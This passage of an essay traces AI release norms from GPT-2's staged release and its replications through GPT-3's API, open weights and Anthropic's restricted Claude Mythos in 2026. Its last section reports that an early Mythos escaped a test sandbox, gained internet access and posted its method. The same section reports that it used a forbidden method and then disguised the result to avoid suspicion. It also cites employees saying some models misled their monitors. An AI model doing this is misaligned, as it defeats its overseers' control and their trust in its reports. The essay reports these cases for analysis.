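Zellers's group began work on Grover in April and finished in late May. They used GPT-2's design but trained the model on 120 gigabytes of news, so that it could write an article to match a user's headline. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported that training took two weeks on 256 of Google's processor cores, at 30 cents per core-hour, and that collecting the data cost another $10,000. They concluded that real adversaries could easily do the same.

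They also had evidence that open models help defenders. After training on 5,000 of Grover's articles, an adapted version of Grover could tell its articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors. With at most a few hundred articles from the largest Grover, it did no better than guessing, but adding text from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. That result fits staged release fairly well, because it suggests that defenders can prepare for a large model by training detectors on text from a smaller one. Once a detector is public, though, forgers can run their own articles through it and post only the ones that pass. Shevlane and Dafoe report that articles filtered this way were harder to catch.

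Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had never worked with this kind of network before and had put about 200 hours into the project. He was already borrowing some of Google's chips through a free research programme, but had given up for lack of hardware when Google offered him a much larger machine.

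Jack Clark called Leahy within a day and described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published. Leahy was still inclined to release the model when he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of future superintelligent systems. Shlegeris thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that laboratories would one day need to take their time over far more dangerous systems, and that OpenAI was trying to establish the habit. This norm-setting argument had its clearest success of the episode with Leahy, who changed his mind at once because he did not want to become known as the first person to break such a norm.

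Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed poorly. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, the last-word test, was 109, worse than the record GPT-2 had broken. Leahy came to doubt that the copy was even as dangerous as the small model. So he had not shown that an undergraduate could replicate GPT-2, though Zellers thought he had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data.

Two master's students at Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 after failing to get access from OpenAI to study it. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues observed that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate, and they published their own model's weights. Their model generally scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released two days earlier. They used half a million dollars of computing over ten attempts, but the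 first attempt was the best, so the job was easier than that figure suggests. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait over a month could do it for less than $10,000. Because OpenAI had withheld its training text, the students also published a substitute, OpenWebText, which found new users during the chatbot boom, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

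Salesforce's CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer, because users can choose a style with a label, including one for Reddit's forum on conspiracy theories. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) released every version. In *CTRL*, they cited openness and replicability as scientific values and argued from history that voluntary moratoriums by scientists are inadequate for governing technologies with so many uses. They said they had instead sought a review from experts at the Partnership on AI. But Shevlane learned that the Partnership's staff had only supplied a list of questions, without recommending whether to release the model, and that Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

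### Who held back, and how much time OpenAI gained

Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which then made conversational software, had trained its own version of GPT-2 and said in May that it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were overestimating the risk of fake news but deferred to colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". In August the chipmaker Nvidia published the code for Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but not the weights. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, believed Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. If so, the fuss over GPT-2 influenced even companies that did not share OpenAI's fears.

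Nvidia's code nevertheless made it much easier for anyone with enough of its chips to train a similar model. Google likewise provided hardware or technical help for all four models in the table. Gokaslan attributed this help to commercial interest, since papers on large models advertised the chips that had trained them. He said Google's staff had asked him to release OpenGPT-2 quietly. The companies that sold computing power had good reason to encourage copies of GPT-2 while OpenAI was asking other laboratories for restraint.

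Shevlane estimates that someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 after four to seven months. The four-month figure seems to allow for Grover. Zellers sent that model to people who emailed him, and he did little more than search for their names first. The seven-month figure fits September, when CTRL and the largest Grover became public. Six months is probably the fairest figure for an ordinary spammer, because OpenGPT-2 was online by late August. A government with $35,000 and a few competent engineers could have had such a model much sooner.

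Six months is a significant delay, longer than critics who called the policy futile had predicted. OpenAI might have gained more time by giving researchers more access, since the Washington and Brown groups built their models partly because they could not study GPT-2. OpenAI also used the delay for research, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial work on a system's social effects can take from weeks to years. The harm to science was real but limited. Most researchers went without the full model for nine months, and some spent that time rebuilding a model that already existed.

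OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. Cameron admitted that the copies had contributed to the decision. By then, withholding the model protected very little. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results. Training has become far cheaper since. In May 2024, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024).

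Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI had largely failed to find out how far replication efforts had got. Grover's makers did not contact OpenAI before their first release, and neither the Brown students nor Salesforce consulted OpenAI's policy team. Leahy did talk to OpenAI before releasing anything, and his was the only one of the four models whose weights stayed private until OpenAI had released its own.

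## How later release decisions took up the argument

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, researchers still had no agreed rule for when to hold a model back. Looking back on 2019, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that many machine learning researchers had been critical of the withholding, while people in AI policy had largely welcomed the attempt to start a norm, even with a model that was not especially risky.

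In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof described a weakness in any such norm, which she called "the pretext problem". A company can overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Crootof wanted companies that hold something back to explain what their system can do and why they are worried, so that others can judge the reasons and publicly criticise bad ones. On this view, the row over GPT-2 was a useful part of making a norm. But outsiders need evidence to judge the reasons, and in February 2019 OpenAI had published little about misuse.

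### Quiet refusals and impact statements

In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but did not release it, citing concerns about safety and bias. The next month Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, and let only a small group of academics try it. Neither decision caused a backlash comparable to the one over GPT-2. Researchers' anger at OpenAI probably had at least as much to do with the publicity and the company's name and promises as with the withheld weights.

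In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, required all authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, in their papers. Shevlane noted that authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics in these statements. The following year NeurIPS replaced the required statement with a checklist, much as Ryan Lowe had proposed in 2019. Neither measure settled the dispute over GPT-2, because authors could still release software after describing its dangers.

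### Selling access to GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June of that year, it began selling API access to the model. OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: the income would pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

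The third reason addressed a problem that Miles Brundage had stressed in 2019, that nobody can take back published weights. With an API, OpenAI could allow harmless uses while refusing others, and revise its rules as it learned what customers did. Shevlane counts both among the API's strengths as a way to govern a model. The API also partly met the researchers' complaint, since those OpenAI admitted could test the full model instead of a weaker version. But they could not examine its weights, and they needed OpenAI's permission to continue.

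The restriction on GPT-3 also made Crootof's pretext problem worse. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, but the company earned nothing directly from withholding that model. Restricting GPT-3 both kept spammers out and brought money in, so a sceptic could no longer learn much about the company's motives from the policy itself.

Cost was a much greater barrier to copying GPT-3 than it had been to copying GPT-2. Outsiders estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, which Shevlane calls a "compute moat". Connor Leahy, who had kept his own copy of GPT-2 private, helped found EleutherAI in 2020 to build open alternatives to GPT-3, but by February 2022 its largest model had only 20 billion parameters. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's size on request that May, and an international group published another for public download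 in July. These models came about two years after GPT-3, while OpenGPT-2 had taken six months. The critics' claim that someone would soon make a copy had become much weaker, at least for a while.

### The return of open weights

Nathan Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) begins its timeline of important open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Meta at first gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked them online within about a week. Meta let the public download Llama 2 that July. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was closely involved, and watching developers build on the models made him a fierce advocate of open release. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost less by giving a model away than a company that sold access would have.

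Chinese companies supply most of the entries on Lambert's timeline from late 2024 onward. These entries include DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said earlier that year that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI wanted developers to be able to run and adapt a model on their own machines, and it wanted widely used open models to come from the United States. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, as someone misusing it might. They reported that even this version fell short of the level the company classed as high risk. Delip Rao had complained in 2019 that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving GPT-2 dangerous,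 and the company was now running such tests to justify publishing a model.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had defended OpenAI's caution in 2019. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

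No rule required this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments on dangerous models. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic relied on its own judgement, though most of the other circumstances had changed.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
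|---|---|---|
| Main misuse feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Break-ins through software flaws |
| Evidence at the announcement | Text samples and language tests | Real flaws, working attacks, outside tests |
| Early access | Four research partners, from May | About 50 organisations, plus outside testers |
| General release | Weights, after nine months | Similar models through Anthropic's servers, after two months |
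| Comparable open model | After six months | After four months, for hacking only |

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two cases most fully and finds that the main difference is the evidence. Mythos discovered a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts.

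Anthropic could not describe most of its findings without helping attackers, so for many of the unpatched flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that cannot be used to recover the document. Once the software's makers have patched a flaw and Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April. This partly answers Hugh Zhang's 2019 objection that nobody could check a result that a laboratory kept to itself.

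A delay also suits the harm Anthropic feared better than the harm OpenAI feared in 2019. The EFF objected then that nobody could patch that harm, whereas software makers can patch flaws in their code. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by 2 June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that it was admitting about 150 more organisations. But it also wrote that people could not verify and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. The count therefore overstates what defenders gained from the delay.

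### What the critics said this time

LeCun hardly changed his view. NewsX reported that on 9 April he posted "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was replying to Aisle, an AI security company, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could replicate much of Anthropic's analysis of software flaws, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. If Aisle was right, Anthropic had exaggerated how special its model was, but many more people could already find such flaws, which is worrying. Aisle's claim was also about analysing flaws, while the Firefox test suggests that Mythos had advanced most in exploiting them.

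Other doubts about Mythos resembled Zachary Lipton's view that GPT-2 was science as usual. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". He said many of his colleagues thought the model was pretty much what they had expected. But this time an outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. It found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could do them at all before April 2025. The institute's test systems lacked many real-world defences, so the figure does not show how often Mythos could break into a well-run company.

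Some people who had come to distrust such warnings took this one more seriously. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but expected that Anthropic's caution was justified. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, recalled that people had called open models extremely dangerous after GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and that both times the fears had passed. He still found the threat to software "far more tangible" than the earlier ones, and accepted that a model might one day be so capable at hacking that releasing its weights would be morally doubtful.

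Lambert objected to leaving one private company to determine the security of software the whole world uses. He argued that strong open models would make the danger easier to assess, much as the EFF had argued about GPT-2. Anthropic had given access to far more organisations than OpenAI had, but it chose them for the software they maintained. Academics who wanted to study the model had no general right to access it.

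Other companies soon restricted models too. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted users a week after the Mythos announcement, according to *Too dangerous to release*, a feature in Nature. In the feature, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, predicted that Mythos would be the first in a series. By 24 April, TIME had also reported that access to GPT-Rosalind was restricted because of concerns about biological research, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

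### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic never claimed that it could keep such abilities to itself. Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, told WIRED in April that the world should prepare for these abilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months (repeated in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*). In June the company expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. By that measure, an open-weight model had almost caught up four months after the announcement and about six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos.

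Anthropic had an interest in stressing the danger from a Chinese rival, and GLM-5.3 may have been weaker at other things. Still, general estimates of the gap are similar. In Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put leading Chinese models roughly six months behind American ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

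Not everyone who has a model's weights can run it. Lambert guessed in April that running a model of Mythos's size would take about a hundred of Nvidia's high-end chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day. That would stop most of the lone spammers people worried about in 2019, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Amodei argued in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying release. The company had had models of this class since February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Amodei was answering a critic of the company, and nobody outside it can measure what it gave up. It may also have given up less than it appears, because Mythos seems to have been expensive to run. Lambert noted that its price was five times that of Anthropic's previous top model.

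### Control after release

The argument with researchers continued after a model was released through an API in June. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, passed risky requests to an older model and notified users when this happened. But it downgraded requests that seemed to involve distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) without notice. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, AI researchers were shocked and accused Anthropic of hampering open research and misleading its users. The company apologised. Researchers who use an API, unlike those who have the weights, have to trust that the model answering them is the one they chose.

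The US government then went further than any developer had and blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5. LeCun, who had left Meta by then, compared this in June to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He was more moderate than in his 2019 tweet about babies, since he now accepted that some restrictions might be justified. He was also defending access to models whose weights Anthropic had never published, though he called that closedness a fundamental flaw. LeCun had a commercial stake, since his new company, AMI Labs, was committed to open source.

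*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes two open letters that divided the industry in a new way that July. Microsoft led the first, dated 24 July, which supported open weights and was signed by 235 companies. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the risk. OpenAI, which researchers had mocked as "ClosedAI" in 2019, added its name later. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never advocated banning open weights, but Amodei warned that people could use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

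On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and Clark signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter concerned how fast companies should build new models. That question had hardly come up in the row over GPT-2, which was about whether to share a model that already existed.

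Some researchers still considered openness the main issue. In October the machine learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) wrote in *The World Is Something We Make* that the field had advanced for decades because people shared data, code and tests, and that it "took a hard 180" into closed development with large language models. Zhang had feared this in 2019, though by 2026 many open-weight models had made the field less closed than he might have expected.

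### Doubts about the models themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic had mainly feared what other people would do with GPT-2 and Mythos, but The Decoder recounts that Anthropic also described misbehaviour by Mythos itself. During internal use, an early version escaped a secured test environment, gained internet access and posted details of its method on public websites. In another case, the model obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found such behaviour rarer in the final version than in earlier models, but warned that the consequences could be worse because the model was more capable.

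In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

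Keeping the weights private, the measure disputed in the case of GPT-2, does less against this danger. It stops outsiders such as spammers from misusing a model, but a model that deceives its developers can still do harm inside the company or escape the company's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether. Others favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. Outside researchers would then have even less to examine than in February 2019, when OpenAI gave them a small model and a paper.
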